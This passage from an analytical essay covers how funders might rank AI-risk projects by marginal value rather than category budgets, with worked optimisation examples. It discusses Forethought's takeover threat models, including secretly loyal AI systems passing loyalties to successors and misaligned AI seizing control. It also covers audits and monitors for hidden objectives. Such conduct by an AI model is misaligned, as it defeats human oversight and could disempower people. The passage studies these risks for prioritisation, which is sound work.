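| we especially want to avoid achieving nothing | comparing causes, and projects across causes, in order to diversify |
| the world is changing fast | comparing causes, with quick investigations |
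| one cause can draw on far more outside money or expertise | comparing projects within that cause |

AI risk fits several of these rows, which lead to different conclusions. The field changes quickly and there is little evidence about projects, which favours comparing causes. But if a few projects are many times better than the rest, the funder should compare projects directly. The researchers say the spread of project values within and between causes still needs to be measured.

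The row about missing information is the most direct challenge to Plant. The researchers suggest that it is often easier to estimate how much the world would gain from avoiding dangerous AI than how much one project would contribute, much as it can be easier to model the climate than the weather. That seems true of scale but less clearly true of good done per dollar, because a funder who can't say what any project would achieve doesn't know what the money would buy.

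### When does a cause become an intervention?

The team used three broad causes: global health and development, animal welfare, and global catastrophic risks. Under this division, comparing misalignment with misuse counts as work within a cause, so the 89.4% could include much of the comparison that a funder of AI safety needs.

A reader raised a general version of this point in the comments on the study. Causes can be broad or narrow. If one cause covers everything, all prioritisation happens within it. If we keep dividing causes, "animal welfare" becomes "wild animal welfare", then "wild invertebrate welfare", and eventually we reach what everyone would call interventions. The reader concluded that there may be no fundamental difference between causes and interventions. MacAskill had recently proposed that effective altruists recognise AI safety, AI-enabled coups and several other AI topics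 as separate causes. Comparing them is cause prioritisation on his list, but within-cause prioritisation on a list with a single entry for AI.

One of the researchers agreed that the distinction disappears if each "cause" is as narrow as malaria nets in Uganda. But he thought the study's findings would still hold if causes were divided more finely, because people who compare plant-based meat with corporate campaigns are still not comparing either with nuclear security. The reader answered that people who weigh present against future generations are also staying within a larger category, "human welfare", and everybody calls that cause prioritisation. The researcher conceded that this was a real tension, but argued that there was still a practical difference. The broader a cause is, the more varied its projects are, and the more its evaluators have to rely on abstract generalities. A meaningful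 cost-effectiveness analysis is possible for a particular campaign, but not for "animals".

This makes the difference between ranking risks and ranking projects one of degree, which helps Plant's case. It also suggests a way to divide the work. The reader proposed that specialists could each rank a few neighbouring causes and then join their rankings. For example, if farmed animals rank above present people, and wild animals above farmed animals, then wild animals rank above present people. The researcher doubted that this would often work. He said specialists tend to argue over whatever decides their own comparison, and many never estimate cost-effectiveness. Those who do may use units that have no meaning in a neighbouring field. An alignment specialist's ranking can be combined with a biosecurity specialist's only if both have scored their projects in the same units.

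## How does ranking by marginal value work, and why do the labels drop out?

Once a funder has scored every project in the same units, dividing up the money is a standard optimisation problem. Let xᵢ be the spending on project i, T the total budget, and pₛ(x) the probability of scenario s given all the spending. The funder then chooses the amounts so as to

minimise H(x) = Σ pₛ(x)wₛ, while keeping Σ xᵢ ≤ T

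The first sum runs over scenarios and the second over projects. H is the same expected harm as before, except that the probabilities now depend explicitly on where the money goes. The marginal value of the next dollar on project i is mᵢ = −∂H/∂xᵢ.

Suppose the next dollar on project 2 would prevent more harm than the last dollar on project 1 did. Moving a dollar from project 1 to project 2 would then lower H at no extra cost, so the current allocation can't be the best one. The funder runs out of such improvements only when two things are true:

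- Every project that gets money has the same marginal value per dollar, λ.
- No project that gets nothing has a marginal value above λ.

The textbook derivation with Lagrange multipliers gives the same result. It adds a penalty of λ for every dollar spent and minimises H(x) + λΣxᵢ. The derivative with respect to xᵢ must be zero for any project that gets money, so mᵢ = λ for those projects and mᵢ ≤ λ for the rest.

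λ is the *funding bar*, the lowest value per dollar that the funder will accept. It is also the *shadow price* of the budget, meaning how much further expected harm would fall if the funder had one more dollar. If H is convex (roughly, if further spending does less and less), any allocation that meets both conditions is the best one. Otherwise an allocation can meet both and still be poor.

In an invented example, a funder has $30 million to divide among three projects. When project 1 already has $x million, another million prevents 3 − 0.1x basis points of harm. For project 2 the figure is 2 − 0.1x, and for project 3 it is always 0.8. The funder can find the right bar by trial and error. At a bar of 1.5, project 1 gets $15 million and project 2 gets $5 million, which leaves $10 million unspent. At 0.9 they get $21 million and $11 million, which is $2 million over budget. At 1 they get $20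 million and $10 million, which uses the whole budget, and project 3 gets nothing because it is below the bar. According to a survey by Patriksson (2006), the most common algorithms for problems of this kind also search for the right bar, λ.

At this optimum, project 1 has prevented an average of 2 basis points per million and project 2 has prevented 1.5. But another million would prevent the same amount in either project, so moving money towards the one with the better average would make things worse.

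### Why relabelling makes no difference

To solve this problem, the funder needs the scenarios with their probabilities and severity weights, the projects with their costs, and a total budget, but no risk categories. Grouping the scenarios into categories only puts brackets around terms in H, which doesn't change the sum. For example, Project B (information security) is worth 14 + 5 + 5 = 24 if the funder groups the scenarios into misalignment, misuse and power concentration, and 8 + 6 + 10 = 24 if they group them by the source of the danger.

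The ranking is carving-invariant because changing the labels changes neither H nor the allocations the funder can afford, so the best allocation stays the same. If two allocations tie for best, a funder might use a label to choose between them, but expected harm is the same either way.

The proof takes the probabilities as given, so it offers no protection against partition dependence in the estimates themselves.

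Weinstein and Zeckhauser (1973), in *Critical Ratios and Efficient Allocation*, describe a government agency that chooses among independent projects with a fixed budget. The agency should rank the projects by net benefit per unit of budget and fund them in that order until the money runs out. In their example, the budget is 70 units:

| Project | Net benefit | Cost | Benefit per unit of cost | Decision |
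|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 10 | 4.0 | fund |
| 3 | 100 | 40 | 2.5 | fund |
| 2 | 60 | 30 | 2.0 | fund two thirds |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 1.0 | reject |
| 5 | 30 | 40 | 0.75 | reject |

Projects 4 and 3 use 50 units, and the other 20 pay for two thirds of project 2. The total benefit is 180 and λ is 2. This depends on Weinstein and Zeckhauser's stated assumption that an agency can fund any fraction of a project and get the same fraction of its benefit.

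The agency would also reach the same result if it had no budget limit but charged each project λ for every unit it used. A funder could therefore delegate by giving every manager the same bar instead of a fixed sum. If the bar is right, the projects are independent, and the managers count all of a project's effects, their separate decisions will match the single ranking.

In the five-project example, where every project costs the same, the ranking is B (24 basis points), A (22), E (18), D (15) and C (14). The funder can afford the first three, which total 64 basis points, compared with 51 and 60 under the two sets of category budgets. Any bar between 1.5 and 1.8 basis points per million dollars would select the same three projects.

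### The price of a category budget

Category budgets add constraints to the same problem. The funder assigns each project to one category, and spending on projects in category c must stay within that category's budget. Each constraint has its own shadow price, λ_c. Every funded project in category c has a marginal value of λ_c, but λ_c may differ between categories. Moving a dollar from category c to category d reduces expected harm by λ_d − λ_c.

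In the three-project example, suppose projects 1 and 2 belong to different categories with $15 million each. Another million would prevent 1.5 basis points of expected harm in the first category and 0.5 in the second. Moving a million from the second to the first would reduce expected harm by 0.9 basis points, slightly less than the full difference of 1 because the gap narrows as the money moves. After $5 million has moved, the two marginal values are equal and expected harm is 2.5 basis points lower.

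At the equal split, a dollar in the first budget does as much good as three in the second. Weinstein and Zeckhauser compare such ratios to exchange rates between countries. A funder who wants to keep category budgets could at least ask each manager what another million dollars would achieve, and treat large differences as a reason to move money.

If the model is right, category budgets cannot improve the result. Every allocation that fits within the category budgets also fits within the total budget, so a funder without category budgets could have chosen it too. Category budgets do no harm if they match the optimum, here $20 million and $10 million. But those figures come from the ranking, and they go out of date when a project's marginal value changes.

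In May 2026, Rethink Priorities gave similar reasons for launching its Cross-Cause Fund, which divides donations among charitable funds working on different causes. It argued that returns diminish at the level of interventions, and that budgets based on a cause's average or past cost-effectiveness can become outdated.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round combined marginal values with tracks (*SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025). Each evaluator specified a marginal utility function for every application, in effect a curve showing how useful the next dollar would be at each level of funding. Jaan Tallinn specified similar curves for deferring to each evaluator, and he could adjust the final amounts.

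The fund had estimated that evaluators would recommend $2–4 million in each of the Freedom and Fairness Tracks. They recommended $13.99 million in the Freedom Track and $1.8 million in the Fairness Track. The whole round was larger than expected, but the Freedom Track's share also grew, from a fifth of the estimated total to two fifths of the actual total. Applications aimed at freedom received $11.82 million from all tracks combined, so at least $2 million of the Freedom Track's recommendations went to other applications.

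The track budgets in that round were more like forecasts than limits. That fits the idea that budgets are outputs, although some of the shift may reflect Tallinn's trust in particular evaluators.

### What if managers count every benefit?

The managers in the five-project example ignored effects outside their own category. Suppose the funder keeps the fixed sums, but each manager now counts all of a project's effects when choosing the best one filed under their category.

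Under the familiar labels, A and E belong to misalignment, C to misuse and D to power concentration. B fits all three. If the funder files B under misalignment, the managers choose it over A and end up with B, C and D, for a total of 53 basis points. If the funder files B under misuse, they choose it over C and end up with A, B and D, for a total of 61. If the funder files it under power concentration, they choose it over D and end up with A, B and C, for a total of 60.

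All three results are better than 51, so counting every benefit helps. But labels still affect the outcome, and now the label on a single project is enough to change it. None of the three reaches the ranking's 64, because E still gets no money.

The funder could go further and let managers fund projects outside their own category. If each manager also counts every benefit, the first to choose takes B, the second takes A and the third takes E. These choices match the single ranking, so the categories no longer affect which projects get funded.

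### When projects overlap

So far the projects' effects have simply added up. Suppose the two alignment projects duplicate some of each other's work, so that E is worth 18 by itself but only 9 once the funder has paid for A. A funder who ranks the projects once and works down the list still picks B, A and E, but now gets 24 + 22 + 9 = 55. With category budgets based on the source of the danger, the funder still picks A, B and C and gets 60. The budgets do better because they happen to keep the funder from paying for both alignment projects.

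This is consistent with the argument that category budgets can't improve on the best allocation, because B, A and E are no longer the best allocation. The funder's list went out of date after the second purchase, so the funder should have re-ranked the remaining projects after each choice. After B and A, the order is D (15), C (14) and E (9). Picking D brings the total to 61, the most that any three of these projects can achieve.

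The model behind the Cross-Cause Fund uses the same procedure. According to Rethink Priorities, it allocates money in steps of $10 million and recalculates every fund's marginal value after each step. It compares funds rather than individual projects, partly because Rethink Priorities doesn't yet have the capacity to assess many projects itself. A fund that works on one cause is still a kind of category, so the model is only a partial version of a full marginal ranking.

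The overlap between A and E is a case of diminishing returns across a set of projects, which mathematicians call *submodularity*. Let f(Q) be the fall in expected harm from paying for a set of projects Q. Then f is submodular if, for every set Q, every larger set R that contains it, and every project j outside R,

f(Q + j) − f(Q) ≥ f(R + j) − f(R)

In other words, paying for other projects never makes a project more valuable. Risk reduction often works this way. If two independent safeguards each stop a tenth of the AI takeovers that would otherwise happen, the first lowers an 8% risk by 80 basis points, to 7.2%, and the second lowers it by only 72.

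Computer scientists call re-ranking after each choice the *greedy algorithm*. It can miss the best set even when values are submodular, because a broad project that looks best at first may duplicate parts of two specialised ones that would have done better together. But when values are submodular, all projects cost the same and no project ever makes the total worse, the greedy algorithm achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. Tang, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Modified Greedy Algorithm for Monotone Submodular Maximization with a Knapsack Constraint*, credit this classic result to George Nemhauser and colleagues, who published it in 1978.

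The proof uses the gap between the value the funder has achieved so far and the best possible value. Suppose the funder can afford K projects. Adding all K projects from the best set to what the funder already has would close the whole gap. Under diminishing returns, their separate marginal values must add up to at least the gap, so at least one of them would close at least 1/K of it. The funder picks the project with the highest marginal value, so that project closes at least 1/K of the gap too. Each choice therefore leaves at most (1 − 1/K) of the gap, and after K choices at most (1 − 1/K)ᴷ remains. For three projects that is (2/3)³, or about 30%, so the funder is guaranteed at least 70% of the best value. The guarantee falls towards 63% as K grows.

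The guarantee describes the worst case, but a funder can often show that the actual result is closer to the best possible. The original list is a bad guide to what to buy here, but it gives a ceiling. Its top three projects, valued separately, are worth 24 + 22 + 18 = 64. When values are submodular, no three projects can be worth more than that together, so 61 is at least 95% of the best possible result. Tang and colleagues developed a more refined ceiling, tested it on a viral marketing problem, and found that the greedy result was typically much closer to the best possible than the worst-case theory guarantees.

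### When projects don't fit the budget

The 63% guarantee no longer holds when projects have different costs and the funder ranks them by value per dollar. Tang and colleagues show this with a two-project example, adapted here to a funder with $30 million. Suppose a $30 million laboratory would prevent 60 basis points of harm and a $1 million workshop would prevent 4. The workshop prevents twice as much harm per dollar, so the funder pays for it first and can no longer afford the laboratory. The funder prevents 4 basis points of harm when it could have prevented 60. With a smaller workshop that had the same value per dollar, the share of the possible benefit achieved could be arbitrarily close to zero.

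The simplest remedy is to compare the ranking's result with the best single project and take whichever is better. Tang and colleagues proved that this achieves at least 40.5% of the best possible value. (An earlier, widely cited proof of a slightly lower figure turned out to be flawed.) Kulik, Schwartz and Shachnai (2021), in *A Refined Analysis of Submodular Greedy*, showed that the true worst case lies between 42.7% and 42.95%. They also proved that a slower method restores the 63% guarantee. It tries every possible pair of projects as a starting point, extends each pair by re-ranking, and keeps the best result. Earlier proofs required starting from every possible set of three. For 50 projects, the change means trying 1,225 pairs instead of 19,600 sets of three.

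Weinstein and Zeckhauser's agency also does worse when projects are indivisible. If it can't fund two thirds of project 2, its maximum benefit falls from 180 to 160. It could reach 160 by funding either projects 4, 3 and 1 or projects 3 and 2.

The idea of charging each project λ still works for indivisible projects, up to a point. Everett (1963), in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*, showed that it doesn't require smooth curves. (This is the Hugh Everett who proposed the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. By then he was working on weapons systems at the Institute for Defense Analyses in Washington.)

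Suppose a funder ignores the budget and picks the set of projects that minimises harm plus λ times cost. If another set cost no more and left less harm, its total would be lower and the funder would have picked it. So the chosen set leaves the least harm possible for the money it costs.

Everett called the method "fail-safe" for this reason, but he noted that it may not find a solution for every problem. In Weinstein and Zeckhauser's example with indivisible projects, the agency spends 50 units when λ is slightly above 2 and 80 when it is slightly below 2, and no λ makes it spend 70. A reply in the same journal's *Letters to the Editor* (1965) disputed the term "fail-safe", arguing that in some simple cases there seems to be no way to combine the solutions for different values of λ into even a reasonable approximation. The two positions are compatible, because Everett claimed only that any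 solution the method finds is correct.

Indivisibility matters less to a funder that makes many small grants. If the projects are independent, the loss from indivisibility is at most the value of the first project that doesn't fit the budget. Many grants are also partly divisible, since a funder can pay for two researchers when it can't afford three.

### When projects need each other

Some projects are worth more in combination, and then re-ranking can fail even when every project costs the same. For example, two more projects, F and G, could join the five at $10 million each. F develops a test for secret loyalties in AI systems, and G pays for the legal work needed to make companies use it. Together they are worth 40 basis points, but each is worth only 2 alone, because the test does little if nobody runs it and the legal work does little if there is no test to run.

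If A and E still overlap, a funder who re-ranks after each choice picks B, A and D, for a total of 61 basis points. The funder never picks F or G, because each is worth only 2 basis points until the other is funded. But B, F and G would achieve 64 basis points, 24 from B and 40 from F and G together.

Funding F raises the value of G from 2 to 38, so the values are no longer submodular and the guarantee doesn't apply. The loss could be far larger than 3 points. For example, if F and G were worth 400 together, the funder would still pick B, A and D.

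Listing F and G as one package that costs $20 million and prevents 40 basis points doesn't help here. The package prevents 2 basis points per million dollars, less than B (2.4) or A (2.2), so the funder pays for B and A first and has only $10 million left, too little for the package. The funder would have to notice that replacing A and D with the package gains 3 basis points.

Trying every pair as a starting point does find the answer, because one of the pairs is F and G, and B is the best project to add to them. Nemhauser and Wolsey (1978), in *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function*, studied this approach for projects of equal cost. If a funder can afford three projects and has submodular values, their formula guarantees at least 70% of the best achievable value with no starting set, 83% after trying every single project as a start, and 100% after trying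 every pair. They proved that no method using a similar amount of computation can guarantee more.

The last figure isn't surprising, since trying every pair and then adding the best third project amounts to checking every set of three. With seven projects there are only 35 such sets, but choosing 20 projects out of 60 would mean checking about four quadrillion.

The funder still has to find the combinations that matter. *Capturing Complementarity in Set Functions by Going Beyond Submodularity/Subadditivity* (2018) discusses an existing measure, the *supermodular degree*, which is the largest number of other items that can make any one item more valuable. For these seven projects it is 1, because F and G depend only on each other. If real projects are similar, a funder could find most of the important combinations by asking each applicant which other projects their work relies on.

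Specialists in a category may be good at spotting such links. A manager with $20 million for work on secret loyalties would probably see that F and G belong together. But the manager could also propose them as a joint project to a funder with no category budgets, as long as the funder compares whole portfolios before committing the money.

### Other funders

A project's marginal value also depends on what other funders would do. If another donor would have paid for it anyway, the funder's money mostly frees up the other donor's money for something else. Suppose the other donor withdraws a share r of whatever the funder gives and spends it on an alternative. The value of the funder's dollar is then

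(1 − r) × (marginal value of the project) + r × (marginal value of the alternative)

Project A is worth 2.2 basis points per million. If another donor would cut its own support for A by 80% of the funder's grant and spend that money on something worth 1 basis point per million, giving to A is worth 0.2 × 2.2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.24 basis points per million. Although the project itself hasn't changed, it drops from second place to last among the original five.

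When two donors reason like this, each has a motive to wait for the other. The charity evaluator GiveWell described the problem in *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* (2014). GiveWell wanted SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worm infections, to raise $6.3 million in total. A donor with slightly different values thought $8.3 million would be better and told GiveWell they planned to give $1 million. If GiveWell took the planned gift into account, it would recommend that its other donors give $1 million less, and SCI would still end up with about $6.3 million. If the donor had kept the plan secret and given last, SCI would have ended up with $7.3 million. GiveWell set the target at $6.8 million, halfway between those two outcomes, so that donors wouldn't learn to hide their plans.

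GiveWell could have got closer to its preferred allocation that year by using everything it knew, but it held back because it also cared about what donors would tell it in later years. A funder who ranks projects again each round, and always steps back when someone else might pay, could likewise discourage other funders from sharing their plans.

A grant can also attract other money. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund offered some of its grants as *matching pledges*, which pay out only if the recipient raises money elsewhere. Applicants who accepted them got a higher evaluation, because the fund's algorithm counted the effect of the outside money.

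Other funders' labels can affect the ranking. If another foundation has money reserved for power concentration and counts project D as power-concentration work, D is less likely to need funding from anyone else. A funder that ranks by marginal value should take that into account, but its own label for D still makes no difference.

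## Can one scale cover AI takeover, misuse and seizure of power by people?

All four catastrophes in the five-project example have a severity weight of 1, so reducing the risk of any of them by one basis point is worth the same. The ranking depends on that assumption. Suppose S2, in which a group of people openly seizes power with AI's help, is only half as bad as the others. Project B (information security) lowers the risk of S2 by 5 basis points, which would now count as 2.5, so its total would fall from 24 to 21.5. Project A (alignment research) doesn't affect S2, so it would stay at 22 and rank first.

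A funder who ranks projects on a single list therefore needs a view on how an AI takeover compares with a dictatorship or a pandemic.

### What a basis point leaves out

Many people who work on these problems measure *existential risk* in basis points, and some put a dollar price on each basis point. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives the usual definition of existential risk as a risk of early extinction for intelligent life from Earth, or of the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for a good future. Simply counting basis points treats every existential catastrophe as equally bad and everything else as harmless.

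In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves finds that extinction doesn't cover all the cases of interest, though extinction alone would be simpler to count. For example, a misaligned AI could permanently take control of the future and still keep some humans alive, as people do with giant pandas.

A wider definition needs a threshold, such as the loss of half the future's value. A dictatorship that loses 55% would then count in full, and one that loses 45% wouldn't count at all. A project that turned the worse regime into the milder one would get full credit for saving 10% of the future's value, while a project that saved 40% without crossing the threshold would get none.

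Severity weights avoid this cliff. One natural choice is the share of the future's value that a scenario would destroy: 1 for all of it, 0.5 for half, and more than 1 for a future worse than no future. Only the ratios between weights affect the ranking, because doubling every weight doubles both every project's score and the funding bar.

Futures without a catastrophe can also be better or worse. Forethought splits the value of an action *x*, compared with a baseline *b* in which the money is wasted, into two parts:

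ΔEV = (Pₓ − P_b)K_b + Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b)

P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if we avoid it. The first term is the action's *existential impact* and the second is its *trajectory impact*. Basis points of existential risk measure only the existential impact.

Forethought gives the example of a world government that would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but make civilisation permanently 5% less valuable through uniformity and authoritarian control. If we ignore other risks and give the future without this government a value of 1, the existential impact is 0.01 × 1, a gain of 100 basis points, and the trajectory impact is 1 × (−0.05), a loss of 500. The net effect is a loss of 400 basis points of the future's value, but a funder who counted only existential risk would support the change.

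The same gap affects good projects. Suppose a project left all four catastrophes in the five-project example as likely as before but made the other 85% of futures 0.1% better. It would score zero if we counted only existential risk, but it would be worth 0.85 × 0.1%, or 8.5 basis points of the future's value, more than half as much as Project D.

Counting only existential risk would be reasonable if nearly all possible futures were either close to the best or close to worthless. Some people expect this because they think any decent civilisation will eventually work out what is good and do it. Forethought gives the counterexample of an immortal dictator, who might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid finding out. The value of such a future could fall anywhere on the scale. A reader of *Against Maxipok*, a forum post on the same argument, objected that most permanent changes of this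 kind would leave the future less than 10% as good as it could have been, and so count as existential catastrophes anyway. If so, the weight of S2 is probably above 0.9, and treating it as 1 introduces little error.

The pandemic scenario, S3, raises a different problem. On the podcast episode AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, said that a bioweapon would be unlikely to kill everyone, partly because people would also use AI to develop defences. He found it easier to imagine a coup with permanent effects. A funder who agrees and cares mostly about the distant future might give S3 a weight of 0.2, which would cut Project C (misuse safeguards) from 14 to 2.8. A funder who cares mostly about people alive today might do the opposite, since a pandemic could kill billions and a coup might kill few. (Some moral views reject any exchange rate between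 deaths and lost freedom, so no weight would satisfy them.)

### How bad would a human takeover be?

Past dictators needed other people. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that ended up handing back power because so much of society was dissatisfied and the country couldn't function without its cooperation. Forethought's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, which Davidson wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could remove that limit:

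- **Singular loyalty:** leaders replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey them alone.
- **Secret loyalty:** someone builds AI systems that covertly serve one person, and each generation of AI builds the same loyalty into the next.
- **Exclusive access:** a few people keep the best AI for weapons design, strategy and hacking to themselves.

A ruler who no longer needs anyone's cooperation could hold on to power indefinitely. If the coup happened in the country that led in AI, the ruler might also gain control of other countries. Both possibilities are reasons to weight S2 about as heavily as an AI takeover.

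Davidson goes further in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025). He first compares an average future AI with an average person. Evolution often rewarded people for selfishness, while developers reward AI systems for being helpful and honest, and can monitor them more closely than society monitors any person.

But an average AI might not seize power, so a takeover would be evidence that the AI's training had gone badly wrong. We also know less about what AI systems will value than about what people value, so the worst AI values could be worse than almost any human's. Davidson thinks these points make AI takeover look worse, but only moderately. A takeover mainly shows that the AI didn't accept human control, and developers might have failed to make it do so while still giving it fairly decent goals. People who seize power are also more likely than most to be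 self-obsessed, and some are vengeful or sadistic, which seems less likely in an AI.

In what Forethought calls a rough research note, he leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover. One reason he gives to doubt this is that developers may train future systems mostly on automated tasks that reward getting things done rather than being kind.

Several commenters on the LessWrong version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* disagreed. One argued that AI systems trained by trial and error routinely learn goals their trainers didn't want, and that an AI takeover is much more likely than a human one to cause extinction, because almost no competent person wants everyone dead. Another replied that no human has ever had absolute power, since even Hitler needed other people, and that a dictator who could replace people with AI might not keep many alive.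 The first commenter answered that a terrible dictatorship, unlike extinction, can still change.

That last point would be stronger if AI-enabled dictatorships were as fragile as earlier ones. The main disagreement is about what goals an AI that took over would have, and the good behavior of current chatbots is weak evidence about that. Another commenter thought Davidson was right if alignment turns out to be easy and wrong if it's hard, which seems fair.

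The five-project example shows how much depends on the answer. This table changes only the weight of S2:

| Weight of S2 | A | B | C | D | E | Best three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22 | 19.5 | 14 | 4.2 | 18 | A, B, E |
| 0.5 | 22 | 21.5 | 14 | 9 | 18 | A, B, E |
| 1 | 22 | 24 | 14 | 15 | 18 | B, A, E |
| 1.5 | 22 | 26.5 | 14 | 21 | 18 | B, A, D |

A funder with $30 million picks the same three projects at any weight from 0 to 1.25. People who think a human takeover is half as bad as an AI takeover can therefore support the same grants as people who think it is a tenth as bad. Davidson's view could change the grants, because above 1.25 Project D (checks on government use of AI) replaces Project E (the second alignment project).

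S4 is hard to classify because a secretly loyal AI might take over on behalf of a person. Anyone who halves the weight of S2 because human rule is less bad should probably reduce S4 as well. If both get half weight, A is worth 21, B 18.5 and E 18, and they are still the best three.

### Measures that affect several risks

Forethought's report recommends *alignment audits*, which investigate whether an AI system has hidden objectives. Auditors would need access to the model's internals and training data. In the online discussion of the report, Davidson argued that these audits reduce the risk of takeover by both humans and AI. That seems right, since a hidden objective is dangerous whether an executive put it there or it arose by accident in training.

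He said the same of information security. The report suggests that AI companies divide development between separate teams, have several people review all the code, and take a digital fingerprint of each finished model so that anyone can check for tampering. These measures would hinder both an executive who wanted to insert a secret loyalty and a misaligned AI that wanted to pass its goals on to its successor.

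Davidson was less sure about transparency. Disclosing what AI systems can do, and what companies use their computing power for, probably reduces both risks. But someone who trusts one company to win the race and solve alignment might worry that disclosure would hold that company back.

Forethought's 2026 proposals on government use of AI include software that flags suspicious AI behaviour to oversight bodies. The software is mainly meant to catch officials who abuse their power, but it might also catch an AI acting on its own. Project D's benefit in S1 could then be above zero, the value used in the example.

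The same article rates the risk from government use of AI as about as important as misalignment, with far fewer people working on it. It adds that a perfectly aligned AI would still be catastrophic if it loyally served someone staging a coup. On AXRP, Davidson described a president who stages a coup by giving control of a robot army to an AI that seems aligned. If the AI really is aligned, the president stays in power afterward; otherwise the AI eventually takes over. In this case, better alignment research would prevent the AI's takeover but leave the president in control.

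Each basis point moved from S1 to S2 in this way is worth 1 minus the weight of S2. The value is 0.9 if human takeover is a tenth as bad as AI takeover, zero if the two are equally bad, and negative if human takeover is worse. At equal weights, Project A would be worth 17 instead of 22 if 5 of the 20 basis points it removes from S1 ended up in S2.

Some measures against coups could increase misuse. Forethought wants several independent groups to have powerful AI so that no single group has exclusive access, but wider access makes it easier for terrorists or hostile states to get it. Forethought therefore recommends usually sharing strategic planning capabilities widely, giving hacking capabilities first to people who defend critical systems, and keeping military capabilities under the oversight of several government bodies.

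A measure can also shift risk within a category. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Hadshar favoured broad measures, such as better public fact-checking and access to good AI for legislators and judges. Measures aimed specifically at power grabs, including audits for secret loyalties, could backfire by making a takeover by one actor less likely but a takeover by another more likely. If a measure cut the chance of a corporate coup by 6 basis points and raised the chance of a presidential one by 5, it would reduce the overall risk by only 1 basis point.

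### If human takeover is a tenth as bad

On AXRP, Davidson ranked AI-enabled coups second to AI takeover in importance but first for additional work, because so few people were working on them. A commenter on the coups report objected that this might not hold if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover. A successful coup could then be the best possible outcome, because it might end the race to build AI, which causes much of the risk of AI takeover.

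A human takeover that was certain to happen would reduce the future's value by 10%. An AI takeover would eliminate all of that value, so a probability *p* of one is an expected loss of *p* times the whole. If the human takeover completely removed the risk of AI takeover, it would be the better outcome whenever *p* was above 10%.

Finnveden, a co-author of the report who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied to this argument. He agreed that AI takeover would probably be much less likely after a successful coup, partly because the AI would have just had a chance to keep power and handed it to a person instead. But he thought a successful coup would mostly be a sign that alignment had been going well, in which case AI takeover would have been unlikely anyway. Coups would then mostly replace futures in which nobody took over. He added that anyone attempting a coup would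 have to trust AI with enormous power, with few humans willing to help keep it in check.

Another participant doubted that the remaining risk would even be much lower, because the international race might continue and a misaligned AI might keep using a human ruler until it no longer needed one. Finnveden answered that this was partly a matter of definition, because people could call such a future either a human takeover or an AI takeover. Although the label wouldn't change the practical result, as he noted, a budget set by risk category would depend on it.

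Finnveden did accept that anyone who thinks human takeover is only a tenth as bad as AI takeover must be "pretty careful" about how measures against coups affect the risk of AI takeover. At that weight, a measure that lowers S2 by 10 basis points and raises S1 by 1 basis point has no net benefit. He expected the effects to vary a lot between measures. For example, government-mandated alignment audits would help with both risks, while other measures could make AI takeover more likely.

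### A project that lowers one risk and raises another

Davidson thought most measures against human takeover would not increase the risk of AI takeover. But he named one clear trade-off, centralising AI development in a single project, which he guessed would reduce the risk from misalignment and increase the risk of human takeover.

Project H is an invented example of this. It would cost $10 million and help bring about a centralised project, which would reduce competition between companies and concentrate power. Its expected effect is to lower S1 by 15 basis points and raise S2 by 8 and S4 by 2. The table shows its value in basis points, with harms as negative numbers.

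| Account | S1 | S2 | S4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment manager | 15 | not counted | −2 | 13 |
| Power-concentration manager | not counted | −8 | not counted | −8 |
| Full account, equal weights | 15 | −8 | −2 | 5 |
| Full account, S2 counts half | 15 | −4 | −2 | 9 |

If the funding bar is 1 basis point per million dollars, a project of this size needs to score 10. The misalignment manager funds H, but a funder who counts all of H's effects doesn't, even if S2 is given half weight. The power-concentration manager might pay for a campaign against H, so one funder could end up paying for both H and the campaign against it.

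H is the reverse of Project B, whose 24 basis points of benefit no manager saw in full. The misalignment manager gets H's benefit, while the power-concentration manager gets most of its harm. Letting managers veto projects that harm their category would stop H, but the veto would still stop H if S2's weight were 0.1, even though H would then be worth 12.2 and clear the bar.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers whether Western countries should combine their work on *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can. A single project would reduce racing between Western companies, but China might speed up in response. The project could be easier to protect from theft, but it might also attract more serious attacks. Forethought's best guess is that centralising is probably harmful on balance because it would concentrate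 power, and it doubts that centralising would make AI takeover much less likely. It says it hasn't modelled the trade-off between these risks, and it puts the risk of doom from misalignment below 10%, lower than many people do.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* tentatively favours a project run by a coalition of democracies, though concentration of power is one of its main concerns. A project's design may matter more than the number of projects. The 2026 proposals on government use of AI call for a ready-made plan for any government-led project, with several parties on its board, compulsory outside audits and powers that expire. If safeguards like these cut the harm H does in S2 from 8 basis points to 3, H would be worth 10 at equal weights, a bigger improvement than halving the weight of S2 would bring.

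People who argue about what share of a budget should go to work on power concentration may disagree about how bad a dictatorship would be, how likely it is, which projects work, or what other funders will do. A single percentage mixes these questions together. A full account of H lets two funders see whether they disagree about China's response, which is a question of fact, or about the weight of S2, which is largely a question of values. With the original effects, H clears the bar only if that weight is 0.375 or less, and H does more harm than good if the weight is above 1.625.

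The weight also has to be the same for every project, so a funder who lowers it to make H look better must also mark down B and D.

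## Does the ranking still depend on how futures and projects are divided?

Changing the category headings doesn't change a marginal ranking, because the funder still adds up the same terms. But the funder has to decide what counts as one scenario and what counts as one project. S1, an AI takeover with unintended goals, covers futures in which everyone dies and futures in which people survive under AI rule. The five-project example gives all these futures a single probability and a single severity weight.

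### Splitting a scenario

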